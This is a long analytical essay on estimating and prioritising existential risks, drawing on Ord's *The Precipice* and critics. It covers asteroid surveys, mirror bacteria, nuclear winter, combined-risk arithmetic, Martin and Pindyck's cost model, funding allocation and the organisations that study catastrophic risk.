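Ord explained the numbers to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview released with the book. For natural hazards, he relies mainly on humanity's track record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping people out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be about 37%, so the true risk is probably no higher than that. Ord and two colleagues also used the longer record of the genus *Homo* to put the risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

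The argument from humanity's survival record has the advantage of covering natural hazards nobody has discovered yet. Seth Baum replies that it leaves out how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Ord thinks people are less vulnerable than they were. They lived on one continent for most of that record, and now they live on several and grow many more kinds of crop. Ord seems to be right about extinction. Our ancestors survived without power grids or world trade, so losing these would be terrible but need not end the species.

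We can't use humanity's track record of survival to set an upper limit on the risk from new technologies, so Ord breaks these risks into steps. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which gives a risk of 0.1%. For AI, he multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future, to get 10%.

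Steps like these let a reader see what would change the answer. Ord made his 50% estimate before ChatGPT, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a growing number of research leaders expect AI of this kind within decades or even years. Someone who now thought such AI nearly certain this century, but kept Ord's 20%, would put the risk at almost 1 in 5.

Aird (2020) collected these and many other estimates in a spreadsheet. It includes Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 estimates of the chance that, within a century, civilisation collapses for good or all human life ends, which is close to what Ord was estimating.

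| Hazard | Ord, 2020 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 770,000 (asteroids) |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,300,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000,000 (synthetic biology) |
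| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Between 0 and 1 in 10 |

The two sets of estimates are close for asteroids, which astronomers can count. They differ by a factor of more than 300 for supervolcanoes and more than 30,000 for engineered pandemics. Ord warned that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, in the blog post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found that range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and the large differences in the table support his view.

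Ord's estimate of total existential risk is 1 in 6, and his best guess would be 1 in 3 if people kept mostly ignoring the risks. The total includes 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage other than climate change, 1 in 50 for other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia, and 1 in 30 for risks that nobody has foreseen. The last figure is as high as the one for engineered pandemics, but specialists can't study unforeseen risks because no mechanism has been identified. If Ord is right about that figure, some effort should go into general preparedness.

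### What the numbers leave out

Cremer and Kemp also argue that numbers like these hide value judgments. Ord's total includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent return to life without agriculture. He regards this as a disaster comparable to extinction, but someone who cared most about equality or virtue might not. Journalists then misreport the 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction.

Disagreement about values makes total existential risk hard to estimate, but it is a much smaller problem for extinction alone, because people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is left alive. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the two questions, with scientists estimating the chance of extinction while philosophers and the public debate which futures are worth having. They don't want researchers to stop studying hazards.

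In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. The world's emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming less likely.

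Nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to lapse in February 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were so heavily rounded that none had changed enough to need updating.

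Most of the reasons for these revisions came from specialists in a single subject, such as cloud physics or the terms of a treaty. Someone who knew only that the world had become more turbulent since 2020 would probably have guessed that every risk had gone up, and would have been wrong about climate risk.

### The asteroid survey

Asteroids are the best example of what specialists can achieve. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and a father-and-son team, the Alvarezes, first proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers then won bipartisan support in the United States Congress for a programme to find dangerous asteroids. A comet that hit Jupiter and left a mark the size of the Earth helped their case, as did two popular films that followed.

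NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) reports that by 3 December 2025 astronomers had found 873 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly 95% of the total, and expected to find about 50 more. They had found 11,343 asteroids above 140 metres, which could destroy a city, with about 14,000 still to find.

Astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and think there are no others. The chance that an asteroid this large hits the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord puts the chance for the next century at no more than a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the orbits and none of the four will hit. The survey replaced a general worry about large asteroids with a fairly firm estimate of the risk.

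Engineers have since shown that they can move an asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, at 14,000 miles an hour and changed its path. Hera, a European spacecraft, reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to inspect the damage and found a crater the size of a stadium (European Space Agency, *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact*, 2026). Later pictures showed that the collision had flattened one side of the moon.

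However, no such spacecraft is ready. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity currently has no way to deflect the undiscovered asteroids that could destroy cities. Larger asteroids are harder to deflect, since a ten-kilometre asteroid has a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre one. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed methods would work on anything big enough to threaten extinction. The engineers had sensibly concentrated on smaller impacts, which are far more likely, and it took someone interested in extinction to point out the gap this left. Ord also suggests that astronomers pay more attention to comets. The very largest comets are about as likely to hit the Earth as asteroids of the same size, and they are harder to spot and deflect.

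Asteroids are unusually easy to study because their orbits follow simple laws and no one is trying to hide them. The success of the asteroid survey is good evidence that in-depth study can answer a question of physics, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how a future AI or a terrorist will behave.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make the other form, so biologists might one day be able to build a whole bacterium out of mirror-image molecules.

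In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, many of them leading biologists, called in the journal *Science* for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. As ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their argument, it would probably escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria would be unable to control it. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

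The warning fits the argument for depth well. Some people survive an ordinary pandemic because they are immune or are never exposed to the germ. The biologists identified a hazard whose chemistry might remove both protections. A study of trade networks or political instability would not have found it. The biologists needed knowledge of several subjects, including immunology, plant disease and ecology, but they applied it all to one hazard.

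Nobody has built a mirror bacterium, so the argument is inferred from how ordinary bacteria and immune systems work, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no probability. The remedy is at least clear and inexpensive, since no defense is needed if nobody creates the organism.

That remedy also partly answers another of Cremer and Kemp's complaints. They accuse much of the field of assuming that dangerous technologies are inevitable and that people can only hurry to build safer ones first. They note that *The Precipice* recommends research on making AI safe but not a delay in building it. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification. The United States had tried to prolong the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and the treaty seems to have discouraged further research. The criticism of Ord's recommendations has some merit. But the treaty and the call for a halt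 to mirror life each deal with one specific hazard, so a researcher can study a single threat and still take politics seriously.

### Whether specialists exaggerate

One might expect specialists to overrate the hazards they study, because people who fear a hazard are more likely to spend their careers on it, and frightening hazards attract funding.

In the case of nuclear winter, by contrast, specialists have made extinction look less likely. Ord began his research expecting a higher risk from nuclear war, and lowered his estimate partly because the scientists who now work on nuclear winter say they can't see how it would cause extinction. New Zealand, for example, would probably escape the bombs and could fish as well as farm. Carl Sagan, the astronomer who helped develop the theory, did think extinction was possible. Volcanologists also doubt that eruptions could end humanity, though these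 are only two fields.

Disagreement among specialists is a bigger difficulty. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes another survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. "Ask the specialists" is poor advice when people who know the subject well give answers that differ by a factor of ten billion.

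### What would count against a systems account

Supporters of depth also object that accounts of the whole system are hard to test and no use for prediction, because they fit every outcome. If a shock spreads, proponents can cite it as evidence that the world is tightly connected, and if it fades away, they can say that the system was resilient or that the stress is still building up.

Critics have made a similar charge against the sociologist Charles Perrow's older Normal Accident Theory. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack. Cooke reports that critics found the theory vague and difficult to measure or test.

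Much writing about polycrisis can't be tested, but researchers could make the idea testable. The model of stresses and triggers implies that a stressed system should fail more often than an unstressed one after the same shock. Suppose researchers scored forty countries for debt, inequality and food dependence, published the scores, and waited for the next jump in grain prices. The model would pass the test if political crises followed in twelve of the twenty most stressed countries and in two of the other twenty. If crises followed in seven countries from each group, the scores would have been no help in predicting them.

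Researchers could also publish a map of the links between systems and check whether the next crisis spread along them. The claim that crises usually make each other worse would be doubtful if, in a sample of pairs chosen beforehand, as many crises eased each other as aggravated each other. Failing either test would count against particular accounts of polycrisis, but it wouldn't refute the general idea that global systems interact.

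Estimates of existential risk from single hazards are also hard to test. If the risk this century is 1 in 6, humanity will probably survive, and its survival would be little evidence that the estimate was wrong. But the hazard-by-hazard method has the advantage that scientists can test some of its steps. They can check whether a predicted asteroid appears, or whether a collision moves it as far as they calculated. On nuclear winter, one team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Further research on fires and smoke could narrow this wide disagreement.

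### Extinction and collapse

The argument for depth is strong when the risk is extinction. Humanity's survival so far limits how high the natural risks can be, and the remaining candidates are few enough for specialists to study each one closely. Combinations of disasters weaken this argument less than one might expect. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid, and that an engineered disease would be most likely to cause extinction in combination with other factors. But the review also describes total extinction as "a very high bar", even for several of these threats at once.

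The argument is much weaker for the collapse of civilisation. Cities have existed for about 50 centuries and industrial society for about two, so the reasoning that limits the risk of natural extinction to less than 1 in 2,000 per century gives far looser limits of 1 in 50 for the loss of cities and 1 in 2 for the loss of industry. A hazard also doesn't need to reach everyone to bring down governments and trade, so many hazards could do it, alone or together. The outcome would depend on food reserves, alliances and public trust, which an expert on any one hazard has no special reason to understand.

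Specialists in hazards also cannot say whether the survivors would recover. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. Civilisation arose independently at least five times, which is encouraging, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse without recovery, so his estimates for nuclear war and climate change depend partly on the chance of recovery, which research on warheads or clouds cannot determine.

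## The case for treating the risks as a portfolio

Specialists can tell a foundation about each threat, but the foundation still has to decide how much to spend on each one. The value of preventing one catastrophe depends on the chance of the others, even when none of them causes another. By contrast, a planner can judge most public projects separately, since the case for a new bridge doesn't depend on whether the city also builds a library.

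### Independent risks

Suppose humanity faces several independent risks of extinction this century, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. By the same formula as for Manheim's components, its chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Removing risk *i* turns the factor (1 − pᵢ) into 1, so the chance of survival rises by pᵢ multiplied by the chance of escaping all the other risks. Preventing a pandemic doesn't help humanity survive if an asteroid would have killed everyone anyway.

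Ord estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, which gives an 87% chance of surviving both. Removing only the AI risk raises that chance to 96.7%, a gain of 9.7 percentage points. Removing only the pandemic risk raises it to 90%, a gain of 3 points. Removing both gains 13 points, slightly more than the 12.7 points from adding the separate gains. The extra third of a point is the chance that both catastrophes would have struck, in which case removing only one risk would not have been enough.

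Progress on one threat thus makes progress on the next more valuable, but the effect is tiny at these probabilities and becomes large only when survival is unlikely. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% lifts the overall chance of survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, whereas the bigger-looking improvement of raising the 40% to 80% lifts it only to 3.2%.

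Risks in later centuries matter in a similar way. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 6 in every century, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six. If the risk were only 1 in 600 per century, doing the same would raise the average from 599 centuries to 600. The gain is one century in both cases, so a more dangerous world doesn't make a single safe century more valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists neglect of this background risk among the errors that inflate the value of preventing extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that believing existential risk is high gives people less reason to call its reduction astronomically important. Their best answer is to find reductions that last. Halving the risk in every century, from 1 in 6 to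 1 in 12, would add six centuries to the average.

### Shared causes and risk factors

The formula for survival assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that relations between the great powers are equally likely to be tense or calm this century. If they are tense, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 18% and that of an engineered pandemic is 6%. If they are calm, the chances are 2% and 0.67%. The averages are still 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, but the risks now rise and fall together.

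| What people remove | Gain if the risks are independent (percentage points) | Gain if both depend on tension (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Pandemic risk | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Both risks | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Tension | 0 | 10.1 |
| Tension and AI risk | 9.7 | 12.1 |

When the risks are correlated, removing only one helps slightly less, because the other catastrophe is more likely to strike in the same century. Removing both still gains more than the sum of the separate gains. But when one of the interventions targets the shared cause, the combined gain is smaller than the sum. Ending the tension gains 10.1 points and removing AI risk gains 9.5, but doing both gains only 12.1, because ending the tension already removes most of the AI risk.

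Great-power tension is an example of what Ord calls an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives his definition as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Ord measures a factor by how much total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. If it has probability *f*, and total risk is r₁ when it is present and r₀ when it is absent, its contribution is

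f × (r₁ − r₀)

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that eliminating the chance of great-power war would remove about a tenth of total existential risk, or 1 in 60 given his total estimate of 1 in 6. If the chance of such a war were one in three, a war would raise the total from 15% to 20%. The 1 in 60 is more than 16,000 times his estimate for asteroids. He said people worried about extinction tend to see an asteroid researcher as one of their own but someone who works on US-China relations as an outsider.

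The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total. They are also easy to overestimate, because r₀ has to be the risk in a world where people prevented the war. Worlds that happen to be peaceful may also have wiser governments, which would make them safer for reasons other than peace.

Ord doubts that most "double catastrophes" matter much, because two unlikely disasters seldom coincide. Even a strong link between them may add little. If extreme climate change had a 1 in 20 chance and raised the risk from natural pandemics tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, that link would add about 1 in 22,000 to existential risk. But a milder strain on governments that raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by only a tenth would add about a percentage point. A risk factor matters mainly through the largest risks it affects. Ord guessed that climate change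 contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, and said he was open to a scarier case if someone could work out the numbers.

### When averting both is worse than averting one

The gains described so far don't account for costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015) included costs in *Averting Catastrophes* and found that society may do best not to avert some catastrophes, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost.

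In the model, the economy grows steadily except when a catastrophe permanently destroys a random fraction of consumption. Each type of catastrophe strikes at a known average rate, independently of the others, and can strike repeatedly. Society can avert all catastrophes of one type by paying a permanent tax on consumption. Its willingness to pay, wᵢ, is the largest share of consumption it would give up permanently to avert type *i*. The cost, τᵢ, is the share it would have to give up.

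Another number, η, stands for risk aversion and describes how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. Martin and Pindyck use η to convert benefits and costs into utility, the economist's measure of welfare:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

In these units the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply, since each tax takes a share of what the other taxes leave. If η is above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

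(1 + sum of Bᵢ) ÷ product of (1 + Kᵢ)

Suppose there are two identical threats and η is 2. Society would pay up to 50% of consumption to avert either one, and averting each costs 40%. Then B = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and K = 1/0.6 − 1 ≈ 0.67.

| Threats averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 2 ÷ 1.67 | 1.20 |
| Both | 3 ÷ (1.67 × 1.67) | 1.08 |

Each project is worthwhile on its own, because society would give up 50% of its consumption to avert the threat and the cost is 40%. Yet averting both is worse than averting one, though still better than doing nothing. Once society has averted one threat, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, and the cost is still 40%. The way the model combines costs also favors averting both. If the two taxes added up to 80%, averting both would score 0.6, well below doing nothing.

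Tackling threats in order of severity can also fail. Martin and Pindyck imagine a large threat that costs a third of consumption to avert, for which society would pay half, and two smaller ones that cost a fifth each, for which it would pay three-eighths each. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which scores 1.33 (higher is better). Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41. There is no simple shortcut, so a planner may have to compare every combination of threats to avert, and with seven threats there are 128 combinations.

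Martin and Pindyck tried the rule on seven catastrophes, using figures they call rough. With η at 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The recommendation is therefore sensitive to η, but with η at 2 a mistake would not do much harm. Averting all seven scores 1.27 and averting the best five scores 1.29, a difference worth about 1% of consumption. The uncertainty about how often a climate catastrophe or a nuclear attack would happen is surely larger than that.

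Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also works well when the projects are few and cost little compared with the size of the economy. Paying for a telescope to search for asteroids doesn't make the world noticeably poorer, so nobody needs this model to decide whether to build one.

### Why the two results point in different directions

Removing one independent extinction risk makes it more valuable to remove the next, but the reverse holds for the catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's model. The size of the tax paid to avert the first catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, so the drop in value doesn't come from that tax leaving people too poor to pay the second. If one of the two identical threats disappeared at no cost, society would still pay only a third of its consumption to avert the other.

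The difference arises because the economic model always leaves survivors, and a second disaster hurts them more because the first has made them poorer. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a disaster that will certainly halve consumption at some future date. Society would pay 33% of consumption to avert it if it were the only threat, but 40% if a second such disaster were also coming. It would pay 60% to avert both, rather than twice 40%, because removing one disaster makes people richer and so better able to bear the other.

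After extinction, nobody is left to become poorer. Removing one extinction risk is less useful while another remains, because humanity may die out anyway. Removing the other risk too makes it more likely that someone will be alive to benefit from removing the first.

The economic model can't represent extinction as a loss of all consumption. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would pay almost anything to avoid even a small chance of that loss. Martin and Pindyck therefore have to assume that near-total losses are sufficiently rare. They allow for deaths by treating a given chance of dying as at least as bad as losing five times that percentage of consumption, but society always survives in their model.

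Their model is thus more useful to a government choosing between very expensive programmes against disasters people would survive, while Ord's way of combining risks suits cheap measures against extinction. A planner who used Ord's method for a programme costing a third of world consumption would ignore the harm done by the tax that paid for it.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Efforts can also be compared by which stage of a single catastrophe they address. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three stages on the way to extinction, each with its own defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. For an engineered disease, these defences might be laboratory controls, rapid vaccination, and isolated communities that can feed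 themselves.

The chance of extinction is the chance that all three defences fail:

chance that it starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then reaches everyone

If these were 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%, and halving any one of them would halve that chance. A planner should therefore look for the defence whose chance of failure is easiest to halve, even if another defence fails more often. Lowering the last number from 5% to 4% reduces the risk by a fifth, while lowering the middle one from 20% to 19% reduces it by only a twentieth.

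Improving one defence reduces the benefit of improving another, because extinction happens only if every defence fails. If better laboratory controls halve the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, halving the chance that the response fails reduces the risk by only another 0.025 percentage points, instead of the 0.05 it would have achieved alone. With independent hazards, reducing one makes reducing the others more valuable, because any one of them is enough to cause extinction.

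Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that all three defences matter, and the arithmetic supports them if extinction is the only concern. But that arithmetic understates the value of prevention for anyone who also cares about smaller disasters. Stopping an outbreak at the start saves everyone it would have killed, including the billions who might die even if a refuge saved the species.

The three numbers also have to describe the same kind of event. If terrorists released the disease during a war that had closed laboratories and borders, the chance of a failed response might be 60% instead of the peacetime 20%, which would triple the risk of extinction. A hostile AI could be worse still if it attacked all three defences.

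### Cross-cutting and targeted measures

A cross-cutting measure, such as larger food reserves, lowers several risks at once. When the risks are small, it reduces total risk by roughly the sum of each risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the measure removes. The measure is better than a targeted one if it reduces total risk more per dollar.

The size of the hazards matters more than their number. On Ord's estimates, a food programme that halved the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids would reduce total existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Research that lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9% would reduce it by about the same amount. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate for AI is far too high would reach a different conclusion, as would someone who cares about preventing famine even if humanity would recover from it.

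Cross-cutting measures have a further advantage in Martin and Pindyck's model, because one payment buys several benefits. They mention a policy against nuclear terrorism that also prevents bioterrorism. In the example with two identical threats, averting only one for 40% of consumption scored 1.20. A single policy that averted both would score higher if it cost less than 60% of consumption.

Ord worries that the idea of risk factors could make people lose focus. Almost any good cause has some connection to existential risk, so people can easily conclude that their favourite cause was the right one. Better education, for example, might well make humanity safer, but so many people already value it that one more donor would change little. The test is how much the extra money would change, and a narrow project in a neglected field will often do better than a small addition to a huge field. Great-power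 war is a hard case because it is a large risk factor, but governments already spend a great deal on it.

### The comparison with finance

Investors spread their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. If they buy shares that don't all fall together, they can lower the chance of ruin without lowering their average return. Calling the risks a portfolio suggests that people who fund work on existential risk should spread their money for the same reason.

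A giver who cares only about humanity's chance of survival has no such reason to split the money. Suppose a grant has an even chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 3 in a million and of achieving nothing. On average it lowers the risk by 1.5 in a million, and because the giver's goal is a probability, only that average matters. A grant certain to lower the risk by 1 in a million is therefore worse. Splitting the money between the two would give an average somewhere in between, and the giver would gain only the comfort of having probably done some good.

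Society in Martin and Pindyck's model does dislike variance, but it doesn't respond to risk as investors do. Investors who are more averse to risk usually diversify more, whereas in the model higher risk aversion can mean averting fewer catastrophes, and when it is high enough society should avert exactly one. In the example of the two identical threats, society would give up 50% of consumption to avert either one alone, whether η is 2 or 4. To avert both, it would give up 67% when η is 2 but only 59% when η is 4.

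*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a training programme, draws a different lesson from finance. Banks that had accepted smaller profits before 2008 would not have needed rescuing, and the authors want humanity likewise to prepare for unforeseen shocks through resilience and diversification. By diversification they mean spreading people over a larger area, for example in island refuges, rather than spreading grants over more causes. This is a better use of the comparison, because losing every settlement at once is far worse than losing them one at a time in different centuries, when survivors elsewhere can rebuild. Spreading people out helps less against a hazard that would also reach the refuges.

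### Better reasons to spread effort

The best reason for funding several fields is that returns diminish. The first researchers in a neglected field can take the most promising questions, which leaves later ones with harder or less important work. Ord draws on this idea to argue that, if people have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world should spend on each in proportion to its share of total risk. The critique of his book objects that he offers no proof of this rule and that it appears only as a conjecture in the source to which the critique traces it.

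In fact the rule is correct for one particular kind of diminishing returns. A world that had $100 million to divide between a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 30, both equally tractable, should split it roughly as follows:

| Effect of further spending on each risk | Money for the 1 in 10 risk | Money for the 1 in 30 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the original risk | $100 million | Nothing |
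| Each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original risk | $75 million | $25 million |
| Each doubling of spending halves the remaining risk | $63 million | $37 million |

Only the middle row follows Ord's rule. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer may differ between fields. According to the critique, the risks are also probably not equally tractable. Much of the remaining work on biological threats is engineering and regulation because scientists understand those threats fairly well, whereas researchers still disagree about how advanced AI would go wrong.

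These splits apply to the world's total spending. If the world already spent almost everything on the larger risk, a donor with $1 million should give all of it to the smaller one. Ord advised listeners to think this way, by considering how they would like the world's attention to its problems to change. The world's portfolio can therefore be well spread even if each donor gives to only one cause.

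Intuition is a poor guide to how evenly to divide money between risks. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between three independent risks so as to minimise the chance of any catastrophe. The best solution depends on the present chance of surviving each risk, divided by how much the whole budget would raise that chance. The money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio rises to match the next lowest, and then to both risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, but they paid too little attention to which risks were most likely to kill everyone. They did no better when the task was phrased in terms of survival, or when they were told by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival.

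The experiment is weaker evidence about real funding than it looks. In the experiment, each extra dollar was as effective as the last, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic. Diminishing returns would justify some of the spreading. The tasks also included chances of survival as low as 1%. But for risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, cutting the larger by one percentage point is only 7% more valuable than cutting the smaller by the same amount, so overlooking the difference would rarely matter.

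Uncertainty about values is another reason to spread money across risks, though it is a stronger reason for some funders than for others. A single donor torn between preventing extinction and preventing the deaths of people alive today could weigh the two and fund whatever scores best overall, which would often be one project. A foundation whose trustees disagree has a better reason to split its money, since a trustee may accept spending half the budget on someone else's priority but not all of it. A government has a similar reason, because it spends the money of people with different values.

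A funder can also learn where to concentrate money by first spreading it. Suppose every $10 million spent in an established field removes 2 units of risk. In a new field, the same sum has a 20% chance of removing 6 units and an 80% chance of removing none, for a lower average of 1.2. A funder who spent $100 million on the established field alone would remove 20 units. A funder who first spent $10 million on the new field, and learned whether it worked, could put the other $90 million wherever it would do more. That would remove a total of 60 units if the new field worked and 18 if it did not, for an average of 26.4.

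According to the critique, *The Precipice* gives little guidance on how to divide money between reducing risks and studying them. The example shows why this matters, but it assumes the trial gives a clear answer. Nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction. A funder can find out whether a vaccine works or a shelter stays sealed, but may learn much less from a grant meant to make great-power war less likely.

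## The organisations that assess many risks at once, and what they find

A foundation that wants to divide its money among threats needs comparable figures. Few organisations assess the whole range of catastrophic risks, and their methods differ so much that their lists barely resemble one another.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Ord wrote *The Precipice* while working there. Grants and private donations paid for most of its research. The university closed the institute in April 2024, after several years in which the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money.

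The institute's researchers relied heavily on philosophical argument and simple probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far to trust an expert who calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The calculation holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

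Suppose physicists calculate that a new particle collider has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times their estimate. Ord and colleagues used the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A generalist can apply this check without knowing much physics, but it is hard to say where a figure like the 1 in 10,000 should come from.

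The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where most of Arnscheidt's co-authors work, is part of the University of Cambridge and also depends largely on philanthropic grants. Its researchers look for what different threats have in common. A 2018 paper, *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (reprinted as Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024), shaped much of the centre's research. It sorts scenarios by which critical systems a catastrophe damages, how it spreads round the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. An engineered virus, for example, attacks the body, spreads by copying itself, and might escape because a laboratory's controls were poor. *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists by a researcher in the field, notes that this classification identifies the food system as vulnerable to many of the scenarios.

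Researchers from the centre also worked on a 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office. The report started from a catalogue of 302 hazards and kept ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten include nuclear weapons and deadly pandemics, but also harmful algal blooms and failures of internet-connected devices. The team left out climate change and AI because it treated both as drivers of other hazards.

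The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a small American think tank that is independent of any university. Its co-founder Seth Baum works in the tradition of risk analysis, which breaks a risk into parts and looks for the weak parts. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Baum argued that natural hazards may be much more dangerous than humanity's long survival suggests. The institute also published a 2023 report by Rumtin Sepasspour on "all-hazards" policy, which favours measures that help against most catastrophes at once. Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and seven reports, in which the eight most common threats were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

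Researchers at the Cascade Institute, part of Royal Roads University in British Columbia, study the links between crises more than the individual threats. They mostly draw causal diagrams of stresses and triggers, and have produced no ranking comparable to Ord's. Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is one of their partners and helped write their 2021 call for a research programme.

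The Odyssean Institute is newer and much smaller. Under its method, experts scan for neglected threats and then use computer models to test policies against many possible futures. A citizens' assembly then debates the results. In 2026 it began its first full trial, on AI, with an assembly in the United Kingdom. In an earlier appeal for donations, it asked for $40,000 to $212,000. The lower amount would fund six months' work on a nuclear project, and the higher amount would fund a full team for up to two years. It needed a further $3,000 to finish a pilot horizon scan.

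The Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012 and gave it part of his fortune. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 estimates come from its report *Global Challenges*, which covers twelve risks to civilisation. The report's summary traces this kind of work back to the Manhattan Project, when physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They concluded that it would not, but called further work "highly desirable".

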